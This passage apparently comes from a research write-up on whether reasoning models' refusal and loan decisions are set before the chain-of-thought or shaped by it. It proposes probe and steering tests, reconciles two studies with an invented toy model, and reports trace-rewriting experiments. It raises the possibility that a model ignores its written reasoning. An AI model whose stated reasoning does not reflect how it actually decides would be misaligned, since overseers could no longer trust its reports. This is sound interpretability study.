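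3. **Look at cases that reasoning reverses.** Find the applications that the model usually denies when answering directly and usually approves after reasoning. If a probe correctly predicts "approve" for these, it has predicted a change that reasoning brings about.
4. **Change the trace on predictable cases.** If a misleading trace reverses a decision that the probe predicted with confidence, the decision was still open. If it doesn't, the model may have been ignoring the text.
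5. **Limit when the steering acts.** Steer the model only while it reads the prompt, and compare runs in which it writes a new trace with runs that keep the original one. If the decision changes only with a new trace, the early state works through the reasoning.

### How early prediction and dependence on the trace fit together

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the trace removes most of the variation in whether a model refuses. This is compatible, even within a single model, with the finding that a probe can predict refusals before the trace exists, though the two findings seem to conflict. The two studies share two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

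Suppose a model always refuses 40 prompts and always complies with 40 others, with or without reasoning. On the remaining 20, it refuses half the time, and the opening sentence of the trace determines which way it goes. This invented model reproduces the main results of both studies:

| Measurement | Invented model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the reasoning | 0.98 | 0.84–0.95 |
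| Continuation variance after a fifth of the trace | 0 | Below 0.2 |
| Prompts with the same majority label, reasoning off and on | At least 80% | 70–97% |
| Standard deviation on an open prompt, before and after fixing the trace | 0.5, then 0 | About 0.5, then close to 0 |

The probe predicts decisions well because most prompts have only one likely outcome. Fixing the trace matters because it determines the outcome for the remaining prompts. Both facts together explain the low variance across continuations, since the first fifth of a trace includes its opening sentence.

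Yamaguchi and colleagues found direct evidence that the opening of a trace can be decisive. They took 32 prompts on which the trace largely determined the outcome and had the model rewrite the rest of the trace from successive sentences, ten times each. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, most of the variation disappeared within the first few sentences, and often after the first. For one harmful request, an opening that began "someone is asking me how" led to refusal in all 15 runs, while one that began "I'm trying to figure out how" led to compliance almost every time. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model trained on traces from the same source.

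In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome of such prompts became fixed more gradually over the whole trace. This is compatible with its low continuation variance, because the model refuses so consistently that open prompts have little weight in an average over all prompts. The two models differ in size and training, so it isn't clear why one settles earlier.

The model may ignore its reasoning on some of the settled prompts, while on others every trace may lead to the same decision. Jia and Mu found signs that reasoning matters more on harder tasks. They inserted a false statement into a trace that had led to a correct answer and made Gemma 2 9B continue from there. It then gave a wrong answer in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, 22% on a test of general knowledge and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively. If loan decisions follow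 the same pattern, the reasoning will matter least on clear applications, which are also the ones a probe predicts best.
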